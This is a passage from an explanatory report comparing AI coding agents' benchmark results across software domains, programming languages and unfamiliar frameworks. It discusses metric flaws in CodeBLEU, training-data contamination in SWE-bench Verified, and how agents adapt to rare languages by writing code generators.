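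The simulator and tests on physical boards gave the same result for 98.3% of the programs that the researchers sampled. But the simulator covers only 41 types of component, which the researchers' AI agents modelled from technical documents and existing driver libraries. Someone writing the first driver for a new chip would have the documents but no existing library.

### Repairing chip designs

Chip designers describe circuits in special languages and test the designs in simulators before manufacture. *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to test agents on 417 real faults from six open-source projects. GPT-5.4 in Codex repaired 70.7% of the faults in April 2026, even though standard collections of code contain 100 to 1,000 times fewer files in the main circuit languages than in Python.

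| Project | Lines of code | Tasks | Repaired by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVA6, a processor core | 403,000 | 35 | 97.1% |
| Caliptra, a security component | 364,000 | 16 | 93.8% |
| Ibex, a processor core | 551,000 | 35 | 91.4% |
| XiangShan, a high-performance processor | 117,000 | 54 | 68.5% |
| OpenTitan, a complete security chip | 1,540,000 | 245 | 64.1% |
| Rocket Chip, a generator of chip designs | 47,000 | 32 | 62.5% |

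Size alone does not explain the differences, since the smallest project has the lowest score. XiangShan and Rocket Chip use Chisel, a less common language, and agents' familiarity with it may explain part of the difference. OpenTitan uses more common languages but combines many components, and repairs often have to keep the circuit, its configuration and its test files consistent.

Simulation is also a poor test of how tidy a repair is. Only 62% of the files GPT-5.4 changed were also part of the original human repair, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. An engineer who has to review every change might prefer Claude Opus 4.6, even though it repaired slightly fewer of the faults (68.1%).

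## Do side-by-side comparisons find routine domains easier?

Studies that used one test on several kinds of software disagree about whether routine domains are easier. In a 2024 comparison, web and enterprise code scored near the bottom, but the researchers did not run the code. A September 2026 comparison used agents that could operate the programs on screen, and the best model did better on web tasks than on mobile apps or games.

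Scores from separate benchmarks cannot show whether routine domains are easier. The top scores of 93.77% on *Vibe Code Bench* and 47.9% on the scientific tasks of Xu and colleagues, for example, come from different models and different measures of success. *DSL-Bench* (2026) points out that when each benchmark has its own tasks, checks and models, it is hard to tell which of these produced a result. Even scores from the same publisher may not be comparable. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) grades general programming with hidden tests but web tasks partly with AI judges, so it declines to compare the two.

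### Twelve kinds of application

*Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DomainCodeBench, earlier called MultiCodeBench. It contains 2,400 functions from popular GitHub projects, 200 for each of 12 application domains. The researchers chose the domains from common topics in posts on technology news sites, developer forums and blogs. They rewrote the functions' descriptions by hand so that a model could not just recognise the original comments.

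Ten GPT-4-generation models received each function's description and first line, and wrote the rest without seeing the project. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely their code resembles the original. The averages in the last column are calculated from the published scores.

| Domain | GPT-4 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | 46.83 | 45.2 |
| Mobile | 46.33 | 39.8 |
| Desktop | 43.15 | 41.0 |
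| Robotics | 42.26 | 41.3 |
| Games | 41.13 | 36.4 |
| Distributed systems | 40.58 | 38.2 |
| Internet of Things | 39.46 | 39.3 |
| Cloud services | 39.10 | 40.6 |
| Data analysis | 39.02 | 35.9 |
| Deep learning | 36.47 | 36.3 |
| Enterprise | 36.40 | 35.6 |
| Web | 34.45 | 33.9 |

Web code had the lowest score for seven of the ten models, and blockchain code had the highest for nine. This contradicts the common claim that routine domains are easier, but specialized domains were not consistently easier either, because data analysis and deep learning also scored low.

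Scores varied widely within enterprise software. Across the nine open models, supply-chain systems averaged 39.77, customer-relations systems 36.61 and content-management systems 33.76. Enterprise resource planning, which covers work such as accounting and purchasing, averaged 33.23, and human-resources systems averaged 31.63. The 8.1-point gap between supply-chain and human-resources systems is not much smaller than the 11.2-point gap between blockchain and web code for the same models. Classifying a program as enterprise software therefore gives little indication of how well a model will do on it.

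### What the models were missing

Zheng and colleagues examined faulty outputs by hand and allowed more than one cause for each. Not knowing the project's background contributed to 97% of the failures, trouble with specialised libraries to 77%, unfamiliar algorithms or procedures to 66%, and misunderstanding the request to 50%. Weakness in a rare programming language contributed to only 2%.

One accounting function had to ensure that each company had no more than one account of the type "Current Year Earnings". The description stated the rule, so GPT-4 did not need to know any accounting. But GPT-4 had not seen the project's own way of querying the database, so it invented a list of accounts. A blockchain function failed because the model lacked subject knowledge. The function should have sent a transaction to a contract's address, but the model used the sender's address.

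The researchers then gave the nine open models extra material. Naming the library functions that the original code called raised scores by about 3 points on average, and supplying the project functions it called raised them by about 5. Doing both raised them by about 7. Adding similar code from elsewhere in the project raised scores by about 10 points on its own, and by about 15 when combined with the project functions.

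That last combination produced the paper's headline average improvement of 38.17%. The average score rose from about 38 to 53, which is 38% in relative terms but only 15 points. The improvement is also an upper limit, because the researchers looked at the correct answer, which a developer would not have, to find out which project functions it used.

With this material, enterprise code's score rose to 49.7, above data analysis (45.9) and deep learning (46.0). Web code stayed last, at 45.1. Missing project context may therefore explain part of enterprise code's low score, but not why web code ranked last.

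### A correct function can score worse than a wrong one

All these scores use CodeBLEU, a measure that compares generated code with a single reference solution and never runs it. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, defined it as a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α·BLEU + β·BLEU_weight + γ·Match_ast + δ·Match_df

The first part, BLEU, comes from machine translation and measures how many short runs of tokens the two texts share. The second part also counts shared tokens but gives programming keywords such as "return" five times the weight of other tokens. The third compares the grammatical structure of the two programs, and the fourth compares how values pass from one variable to another. In the paper's worked examples, each part has a weight of 0.25.

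One of those examples is a correct function that differs from the reference only in one variable name. It gets 75.71 and 76.46 for the first two parts and 100 for the others, so its overall score is 88.04. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a human expert would give it 100.

A different but equally correct solution can lose far more. Suppose the hotel's booking system needs a function `overlaps(a_in, a_out, b_in, b_out)` that reports whether two stays in the same room clash. Here are three versions of its last line:

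- Reference: `return a_in < b_out and b_in < a_out`
- Correct rewrite: `return not (a_out <= b_in or b_out <= a_in)`
- Wrong version: `return a_in <= b_out and b_in < a_out`

The rewrite gives the same answer as the reference for every pair of stays. The wrong version reports a clash if guest A arrives on the day guest B leaves, so the hotel would turn away a guest it had room for. Yet if every name, symbol and keyword in the function counts as a token, the wrong version has a BLEU score of about 86 and the correct rewrite only about 57. The wrong version also has the same structure and data flow as the reference, so its total is about 96, while the rewrite loses points for structure too. A single test with two back-to-back bookings would be enough to rank the rewrite higher, because only the rewrite would pass.

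CodeBLEU could therefore distort the ranking of domains. If web programmers have more ways to write a correct function than blockchain programmers do, web code will score lower even when models write it equally well. The mix of languages may also affect scores, because the data-analysis and deep-learning tasks are all in Python, while the blockchain tasks use nine languages, some of which require more standard wording.

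GPT-4's results give another reason for doubt. It solved 83.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises graded by running the code, while DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 50.6%. But DeepSeekCoder-33B scored higher in 10 of the 12 domains on DomainCodeBench. Zheng and colleagues conclude that general skill does not carry over to particular domains. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 wrote working code that looked less like the original.

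The same objection applies to the gain from similar code. Examples from a project show a model the functions to call, but also the project's usual names and layout. Matching those raises CodeBLEU whether or not the program works.

*SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of context by checking what the code does. Its 3,135 functions call outside web services, such as those that provide weather reports, and a simulated run shows whether each request would reach the right address in the right way. Without documentation, the best model succeeded only 3.76% of the time, partly because a request for the weather in a city does not say which of many services to use. With the correct documentation, the open models in one experiment succeeded between 88.7% and 90.5% of the time. Context can clearly make code work, but the models here needed exact facts, and searching for the documentation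 automatically was far less effective than supplying it.

Zheng and colleagues chose CodeBLEU because running 2,400 tasks in 15 languages would have required many complicated set-ups and a lot of computing. They acknowledge that CodeBLEU does not fully measure whether code works. They also deliberately excluded generic functions. From web projects, for instance, they left out general algorithms and data structures and kept functions close to the business logic or specific to web development. The low web score therefore does not measure performance on the generic code that makes up part of every web application.

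### A different order when the code runs

Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran the models' code in *DOMAINEVAL*. They collected 2,454 Python functions and their tests from public projects, then asked 12 models to rewrite the functions. The table shows pass@1 for each area.

| Area | Functions | Average of 12 models | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 82.44% | 90.38% | 80.94% |
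| Network | 256 | 61.56% | 70.31% | 53.12% |
| Basic operations | 107 | 59.27% | 69.16% | 44.86% |
| Visualisation | 186 | 46.69% | 59.68% | 34.95% |
| System | 100 | 37.50% | 51.00% | 19.00% |
| Cryptography | 100 | 33.08% | 43.00% | 12.00% |

Llama-2-13B-Chat, the weakest of the 12 models, had the widest gap between computation and cryptography, scoring 80.94% against 12.0%. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest, still had a gap of 47 points. Giving the models five attempts at each function raised their scores but only narrowed the average gap from 49.4 to 48.3 points.

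Network code, which includes functions from Django and other web frameworks, is the closest of these areas to web development, and it ranked second. Computation ranked first, although it includes demanding subjects, with one task taken from a quantum-physics module in SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. DomainCodeBench uses several of the same libraries, including NumPy and pandas, to define its data-analysis domain, which had one of its lowest scores. The two benchmarks used different functions and mostly different models, so the metric may not be the only reason for the reversal. But the reversal shows how much a domain's rank can depend on how researchers test it.

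The labels are also imprecise because Zhu and colleagues assigned each function to an area according to its project. A simple check of whether a pandas column contains decimal numbers therefore counts as computation. The popularity of libraries like pandas could have helped the models too.

Two failures by GPT-4o-mini show that the labels "cryptography" and "system" can misdescribe what makes a task hard. In the first, the function had to recover the two secret prime numbers behind an RSA encryption key. The model's approach was sound, but it took a square root using Python's floating-point numbers, which cannot hold a number that large, and the program crashed. Python has a separate function for square roots of large whole numbers.

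In the second, the function had to read a computer's memory use from the output of the Linux command `free`. The model did not account for the output's language changing with the computer's settings, and it read one value from the wrong column. None of the 12 models solved this task. Each task requires knowing a small fact about Python or Linux more than any deep theory.

### Web tasks in 2026

DomainCodeBench and DomainEval tested models that are long out of date, and neither let them run and correct their code. The 2026 benchmarks do not repeat the same 12 domains, but *CUA-SWE* (2026) covers three of them. Its agents can edit code, see the running program in screenshots, and operate it through its graphical interface. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate in every domain.

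| Domain | GPT-4 on DomainCodeBench (CodeBLEU) | GPT-6 Astra on CUA-SWE (tasks solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 46.33 | 55.0% |
| Games | 41.13 | 37.9% |
| Web | 34.45 | 66.7% |
| DevOps | not tested | 80.0% |

Web moved from last to first among the three shared domains. Agents did even better on DevOps, the work of building, deploying and monitoring software. The samples were small, but the gap between 24 successes on 36 web tasks and 11 on 29 game tasks is unlikely to be chance alone. Counting a game task as solved if any tested agent solved it raises the total to only 58.6%. However, the tasks were not matched for difficulty across domains, so the game repairs may simply have been harder.

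Results were less favourable for large business systems. In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 such systems from scratch, each from a specification that averaged 4,363 lines. The researchers ran 5,370 checks on the finished systems, some of which allowed partial credit. The averages below cover eight models in two harnesses and are calculated from the published scores.

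| Type of business software | Average of 16 combinations | Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, identity and infrastructure | 18.8% | 24.90% | 34.35% |
| Industry and workflow platforms | 12.9% | 20.55% | 7.06% |
| Data and content infrastructure | 11.2% | 7.69% | 37.14% |
| Customers and growth | 10.7% | 36.16% | 21.51% |
| Productivity and collaboration | 6.7% | 8.62% | 9.30% |
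| Commerce and finance | 3.9% | 4.62% | 15.65% |

Average scores were about a fifth as high in commerce and finance, which includes orders and bills, as in security and infrastructure. Each type had only five tasks on average, so these figures could easily change. Opus 4.7's score for data and content infrastructure rose from under 8% to over 37% when only the harness changed.

Ren and colleagues suggest that commerce is hard because orders, bills and payments must stay consistent across the whole system. Their own analysis of 480 parts of the generated systems casts doubt on that as the main cause. The software never ran stably in 63.5% of cases, and in another 32.1% it opened but lacked essential parts. Incomplete business logic was the main obstacle in only 3.8%, so most agents never got far enough for their understanding of finance to matter. Some agents also gave up early, such as GPT-5.4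 in OpenHands, which stopped after an average of 36 steps and about seven minutes.

The best agents now pass more than nine in ten tests on small web applications, but these tasks come with a much shorter description and a prescribed set of tools. The difference between the two results is therefore more likely to come from the tasks' size and set-up than from their subject.

### Other ways of dividing the work

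Some 2026 results fit the common claim. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) reports scores by domain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work. After training on artificial examples of terminal work, a small open model with 32 billion parameters rose from 5.0% to 31.7% on software engineering and from 5.0% to 50.0% on data processing, but fell from 2.9% to zero on scientific computing. There were only seven science tasks, and much larger models now do well on scientific work, but we would expect uneven gains like these if training determines which domains become easy.

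*XREPOTEST* (2026) asked models to write tests for existing code. Models did best on data structures and algorithms, which programming textbooks cover, and worse on more specialised or application-specific projects. Not all of these weaker areas are difficult subjects, because an application-specific project need not involve science.

Results by programming language suggest the opposite. On the large projects in *LoLBench* (2026), 28 agents passed an average of 48.5% of the tests for new functions in C and C++ projects and 46.3% in Rust projects. These languages are often used for operating systems and other low-level software. The agents passed only 21.7% in TypeScript, which is common in web applications, and 6.0% in Java, which is common in business systems. A language is only a rough guide to what a program does, and the projects differed in other ways, but these results are hard to explain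 if agents find the typical languages of business software easiest.

Difficulty can vary as much between scientific fields as between science and other work. In *NatureBench* (2026), agents try to match the best published results from papers in the Nature family of journals. They succeeded on 60.0% of relational reasoning tasks, 26.9% of physical modelling tasks and 17.9% of biomedical modelling tasks. All ten agents did better and worse in broadly the same fields, so the differences probably come more from the tasks than from any one model's training.

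Size can produce equally large differences. In *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild 522 Python packages from seven software domains and sorted the packages into five levels, mainly by the number of modules. On a scale where 0 is an empty package and 1 matches the original, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.525 at the lowest level and 0.129 at the highest. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.465 to 0.042. Whatever its subject, a domain would look harder if its sample contained larger packages.

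## How much of the advantage comes from familiarity?

Familiarity matters most when a model has to write code from memory. An agent that can run its code and build its own tools can make up for much of its lack of familiarity, but only some agents do this well. GPT-5.4 solved almost none of 80 simple problems in obscure programming languages when it had to write the code directly, but it solved nearly all of them as an agent. Other agents with similar scores on a standard coding benchmark still solved almost none of the problems in some of those languages.

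If a booking system is easy to write because its code is repetitive, the same program should be harder to write in a rare language, where each token is harder for a model to predict. Researchers can test this by keeping the problem fixed and changing only the language.

### The same problems in common and rare languages

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same 227 hard programming problems in nine languages. The models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two versions of Qwen, all now old, and none could run the code it wrote. The table shows the range of pass@1 across models and languages.

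| Languages | Public GitHub repositories per language | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

Gleam and MoonBit are new general-purpose languages that resemble mainstream ones. Gleam's first stable version appeared in March 2024, five months after the training data of GPT-4o and o3-mini ended. The same models solved most of the problems in Python and Java, so the near-zero scores probably reflect missing knowledge of the new languages.

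The first two ranges overlap, although Python has almost a thousand times as many repositories as Racket. A model seems to need a minimum amount of example code, beyond which more examples help less.

A little training goes some way. Giagnorio and colleagues took base models, which only continue text, and trained them further on the available Gleam and MoonBit code. This raised pass@1 to about 15%. Base models are poor at following instructions, so the researchers then restored that ability by arithmetic on the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

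W_new = W_language + (W_instruct − W_base)

Here W_language is the base model after the extra training, and the bracketed term is the difference between the ordinary instruction-following model and the original base model. The combined model scored above 25%, which was still below the lowest score in any established language.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five much stranger languages, which people invented as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck has eight single-character commands. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can cross in four directions. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. Unlambda builds everything out of a few basic functions. The 80 problems range from adding two numbers to counting how many pairs in a list are out of order.

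The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the best result was nine problems (11.2%), by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. The model had the language's documentation and could revise each program up to five times after seeing what the program did. In these languages, models solved problems only from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

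Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to the languages' rarity and their deliberately awkward design, which would make even a fluent Python programmer struggle. Python has about 340 times as many tagged repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. But rarity does not explain the order of the results, since models scored highest in Befunge-98, which has 86 repositories, and solved no problems in Whitespace, which has 125.

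### Six agents that look alike on ordinary code

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test with coding agents. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow.

Each agent worked through a language's 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It had a short guide to the language and could run programs any number of times on inputs it made up. For each problem, it could submit up to three programs to six hidden tests, and it solved the problem only if one program passed all six.

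| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Average of the four languages | Whitespace, of 80 | Shakespeare, of 80 | Befunge-98, of 80 | Brainfuck, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
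| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to popular Python projects, the six agents score within 6.6 points of one another. In the obscure languages, their scores range from 11.3% to 99.7%. Kimi K2.5 beat GPT-5.4 mini on the Python repairs but solved only about a third as many problems in the obscure languages. Chance explains little of this, because the number of problems solved never differed by more than two across three separate sessions with the same agent and language.

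Using SWE-bench Verified makes the contrast look especially sharp. The same agents' scores span 33.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 43.5 points on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming competition problems. Without Haiku 4.5, the spread on LiveCodeBench would be only 3.2 points.

GPT-5.4 missed one problem in 320. In the earlier test, it had solved at most nine in any one language. Whitespace, in which no model had solved anything, became the easiest of the four languages. Opus 4.6 began by writing an 84-line translator that turned readable commands into the right spaces and tabs. The earlier zeros in Whitespace were therefore probably due more to the difficulty of writing invisible characters directly than to the language's rarity.

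### A program that writes the program

The strongest agents used the same idea in Brainfuck, where writing code by hand is hardest. A Brainfuck program works on a long row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and can change only the cell its pointer is on. The command `>` moves the pointer one cell to the right, and `+` adds one to the current cell. Adding one cell to the next takes a loop, `[->+<]`, which subtracts one from the first cell, moves right, adds one, moves back, and repeats until the first cell is zero.

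Even adding two whole numbers is awkward. The input arrives as characters, so the digit 5 appears as its character code, 53. A cell can only hold values up to 255, so 200 plus 100 wraps around to 44. The programmer also has to remember what every cell contains, because cells have no names.

The agents therefore wrote Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, a technique called metaprogramming. It works in four steps:

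1. The agent writes Python code that keeps track of the pointer. If the pointer is on cell 2 and the next operation needs cell 5, the Python code adds `>>>` to the Brainfuck program.
2. It builds larger operations from these moves, such as copying a cell, comparing two numbers, or adding decimal digits and carrying the one.
3. It describes the solution in terms of those operations and runs the Python program, which writes out the Brainfuck program.
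4. It runs the Brainfuck program on test inputs. If the output is wrong, it corrects the Python program and generates everything again.

Nobody told the agents to use Python to generate Brainfuck code. Opus 4.6 wrote the first three Brainfuck programs by hand, each with at most 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced a 24,500-character program that passed all six hidden tests. It used the same Python library to generate programs for later problems, starting with multiplication.

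In another session, which had looser rules, Opus 4.6's first generator stored each number in a single cell and passed only two of the six tests. The agent worked out that large and negative numbers caused the failures and rewrote the generator to store decimal digits and a sign. Later in that session, it had to check whether one string is a rotation of another, as "cdab" is of "abcd". The textbook method searches for one string inside a doubled copy of the other, but searching is hard in Brainfuck, so the agent decided to try each rotation in turn.

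When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. To enforce the ban, they removed the agents' command-line access, and losing its other uses may account for some of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved far more than the five Brainfuck problems it solved in the earlier test.

The agents could also write the generator in JavaScript or Rust. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77. With Rust, they solved 55 and 79. The agents got around Brainfuck by turning its problems into ordinary programming problems in a language they knew well, so their success still depended on familiarity.

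### Advice or ready-made parts?

Weaker agents might fail because they never think of writing a generator, or because they cannot build one that works. To find out, Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents written advice based on Opus 4.6's work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, and repair the generator when its output was wrong. In a second condition, they also gave the agents a small library of working code, mostly taken from Opus 4.6's sessions. The library contained no solutions to the problems.

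| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With advice | With advice and library | Befunge-98: alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone did not improve Sonnet 4.6's results in Brainfuck, but with the library it solved 64 problems, as many as Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such tools but not build them reliably. Haiku 4.5 could not use them either. The Befunge-98 result is harder to interpret because its library contained only a simulator for Befunge code, which the agents could already run another way.

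Extra attempts did not make up for a lack of this skill. Haiku 4.5's score stayed near zero whether it could run three programs per problem or an unlimited number, while Opus 4.6's score improved as the limit rose. Opus 4.6 also used about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 to solve the first 20 Befunge-98 problems.

A web framework helps an agent in much the same way as this library, so part of the advantage that seems to come from familiarity with web applications may come from good ready-made components.

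These agents had probably seen some Brainfuck in training, since it is a well-known curiosity among programmers. The results show how agents adapt to languages they have rarely seen, and they may adapt differently to an entirely new one.

### Learning a new language from its manual

Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024, is a more practical test than Brainfuck because its designers intended it for real use. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) translated 155 short HumanEval problems into Cangjie and gave them to three models. In one condition, a model could search the official documentation several times before answering. In another, it could also run code and try its solution on public tests, for up to 15 turns. They used private tests to judge whether the final program was correct.

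| Model | From memory | With documentation | With documentation and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 led DeepSeek V3.2 by 42 points when both worked from memory, and by 19 when both had documentation and could run code. Much of the gap therefore came from a difference in familiarity with Cangjie, which the models could make up for by looking things up. The condition with code execution also had better search tools, so running code does not account for all of the final gain. But when Shen and colleagues removed Qwen3-Max's ability to run and test code and kept the search tools, its score fell by 20 points, to 53.5%.

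Existing code also helps. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote only 3.2% of the Cangjie programs correctly from memory, but it repaired 18 of 32 faulty Cangjie programs without any documentation. A nearly correct program already shows the model the language's grammar. Each repair task was also a well-known algorithm with one fault, so the model may have recognised what the program should do.

HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models had probably seen its problems and their Python solutions. They had to learn Cangjie, but perhaps not how to solve the problems, which is a limit of the whole experiment.

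### Learning or remembering?

A high score can also come from contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks were in the training data. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in SWE-bench Verified.

Researchers first asked models about the tasks without showing them any code. Each model received a task's identifier and a few fragments of the problem description, and human experts revealed more fragments round by round. The experts looked for correct details that were not in the prompt, such as the name of the file that needed fixing. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%.

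A model that remembers a task might still be able to solve it without the memory. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which they disguised the projects but kept the same faults to repair. They reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files, classes and functions, changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote some code without changing what it did. For example, a class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`.

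| Model and tasks | Solved, original | Solved, renamed only | Solved, fully disguised | Extra steps when fully disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 500 tasks | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 116% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 500 tasks | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1, 500 tasks | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.3% | not tested | 17.3% | 8% |

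GPT-5.4 mini scored 46.8%, well below its 73.0% in the comparison of six agents, which used a different harness. Gemini was tested on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its large drop is not typical of the benchmark.

The full disguise lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points, and renaming caused most of the drop. The effect of renaming may not be due to familiarity, because good names help anyone who reads the code. A programmer who had never seen the project would also find `QuerySet` more informative than `LedgerSuite`.

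The 110 newer tasks were meant to settle the question, since they date from after GPT-5.4 mini's release. The disguise did not change the agent's score on them. But the agent solved only 19 of these tasks, so a drop proportional to the one on the older tasks would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could have hidden it. Step counts are better evidence. The disguise increased them by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones, so it mainly removed something the agent knew about the old projects.

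In one Django task, an agent needed 37 steps with the original names and 217 with disguised names, but it submitted the same fix both times. The researchers analysed the extra steps of two models in detail, and more than 80% of those steps went into finding and understanding the relevant code.

The four models solved between 8% and 25% fewer of the older tasks when the tasks were disguised. Memory may have contributed more than this drop, because a model could still recognise a fault by its logic. But most of the models' success did not depend on familiar names and layouts. A company's private booking system is more like the disguised projects than the originals, because a model knows the general patterns of such software but has never seen the company's files.

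### Languages people use at work

Many professions have their own domain-specific language (DSL). *DSL-Bench* covers 18 languages, including Verilog for chip design, Terraform for setting up cloud servers and OpenQASM for quantum computing. It tests seven models, none of them a leading closed model. The models wrote each program in one attempt, without documentation or tools.

On average, 31.4% of the programs were valid code in the language, but only 11.6% did what the task required. The choice of language accounted for 77% of the variation in success and the choice of model for only 8%. Average success was 47.1% for GDScript, a game-programming language, and zero for three of the scientific languages.

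The low scores from memory resemble those in Gleam and Cangjie, and the remedies are similar too. In five of the languages, the researchers let models look up documentation and examples, then repair their programs using feedback from the benchmark's evaluator. Together these raised success by an average of 16.3 points. Lookup alone added 8.0 points, and feedback on a first attempt added 3.8. The feedback came from the evaluator itself, so the gains might have been smaller with hidden tests.

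It is unclear how the strongest agents would do on these tasks. GPT-5.4's success at repairing chip designs suggests they would do much better, since those projects also use languages far rarer than Python.

Familiarity can also do harm. SysML v2, a language for describing complex systems such as vehicles, has a different syntax from the version it replaced. Models often wrote something close to the old syntax, much as the agents working on Karpathy's nanochat kept restoring the standard component they knew. When a language has changed like this, telling a model to use the new version may not be enough, and current examples or a strict checker are likely to help more.

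### An obscure language is not an obscure subject

The problems in the Brainfuck experiments required no specialist knowledge. An agent writing a program to add 200 and 100 can compute the correct answer, 300, without running the program, so it can write its own tests and detect when the program is wrong. This made the cycle of generating, running and repairing code possible.

The hotel's VAT rule is the opposite case. An agent can write it in Python, its most familiar language, and the program will run even if the rate is wrong. To write a useful test, the agent first has to find the law and interpret it correctly.

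*DSL-Bench* offers some evidence that subject matter affects performance more than notation does. It rates each language by how much specialised vocabulary it uses and how closely it resembles common languages. Success was lower in languages with more specialised vocabulary (a correlation of −0.51), and resemblance to common languages was a weak predictor of success. The estimate is rough because it covers only 18 languages, and the plausible range for the correlation runs from −0.77 to almost zero.

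Difficulty can also come from structure. One of the languages describes a robot's behaviour as a tree of conditions and actions. It uses few specialised terms and is written in XML, a very common format, yet models succeeded on only 0.7% of its tasks, often because they arranged the tree wrongly.

Verilog and Verilog-A offer the closest comparison of different subjects in similar notation, since they share much of their syntax. Verilog describes digital circuits, while Verilog-A describes analogue ones, in which voltages and currents vary continuously and must obey physical laws. Models averaged 42.4% on Verilog, the second-best result of the 18 languages, and did much worse on Verilog-A. Verilog-A is also less common and had only 36 tasks, so the physics may not fully explain the gap.

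## Can agents work from a company's own rules and libraries?

Coding agents can learn part of an unfamiliar library from its documentation and source code, but not yet reliably. They have more trouble when the requirements are scattered among colleagues and old records. In a November 2026 test of that situation, the best agent completed 8 of 101 assignments.

An ordinary booking system that uses a hotel group's own pricing library can be hard for an agent to change, even though the system's language, subject and most of its code are familiar. The agent can look up an unfamiliar language such as Cangjie or Verilog-A on the internet, but not the pricing library, and the library's files may not explain why the code treats some guests differently.

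### New frameworks in place of private ones

Private code is hard to use in a public benchmark because publishing the tasks would reveal the code. *KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 11 new public frameworks, most of them created since March 2024. For each framework, it includes the documentation, source code and usage examples, about 77,000 lines on average.

The researchers then selected 131 core functions from 25 projects that use these frameworks. They skipped helper functions, such as those that read settings, because these require little knowledge of the framework. A model receives a function's description and first line and writes the rest, which averages about 50 lines. It solves the task only if the function passes every test. For frameworks without suitable projects, the researchers wrote 107 multiple-choice questions.

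Ten models first tried the functions without the collected documents. Kimi K2 Instruct had the highest pass@1, at 8.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 6.1%. Leading models score above 90% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of the errors from the model they analysed were calls to functions that don't exist or calls to real functions with the wrong arguments. In one case, the model had no information about a class called `FixedKLController` and generated plausible but made-up names such as `compute_kl_divergence`. A compiler or a quick run exposes most of these mistakes.

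The next largest group of errors is harder to notice. One reinforcement learning framework stores one kind of reward, `rm_scores`, for each token of a model's answer and another, `acc`, for the whole answer. Developers who use the framework follow this convention, but the task did not state it, and the coding model combined the two as if they were the same kind. If a program added an `acc` of 1 to every token, a correct answer of 100 tokens would earn 100 points and a correct answer of 10 tokens would earn 10, so training would favour long answers.

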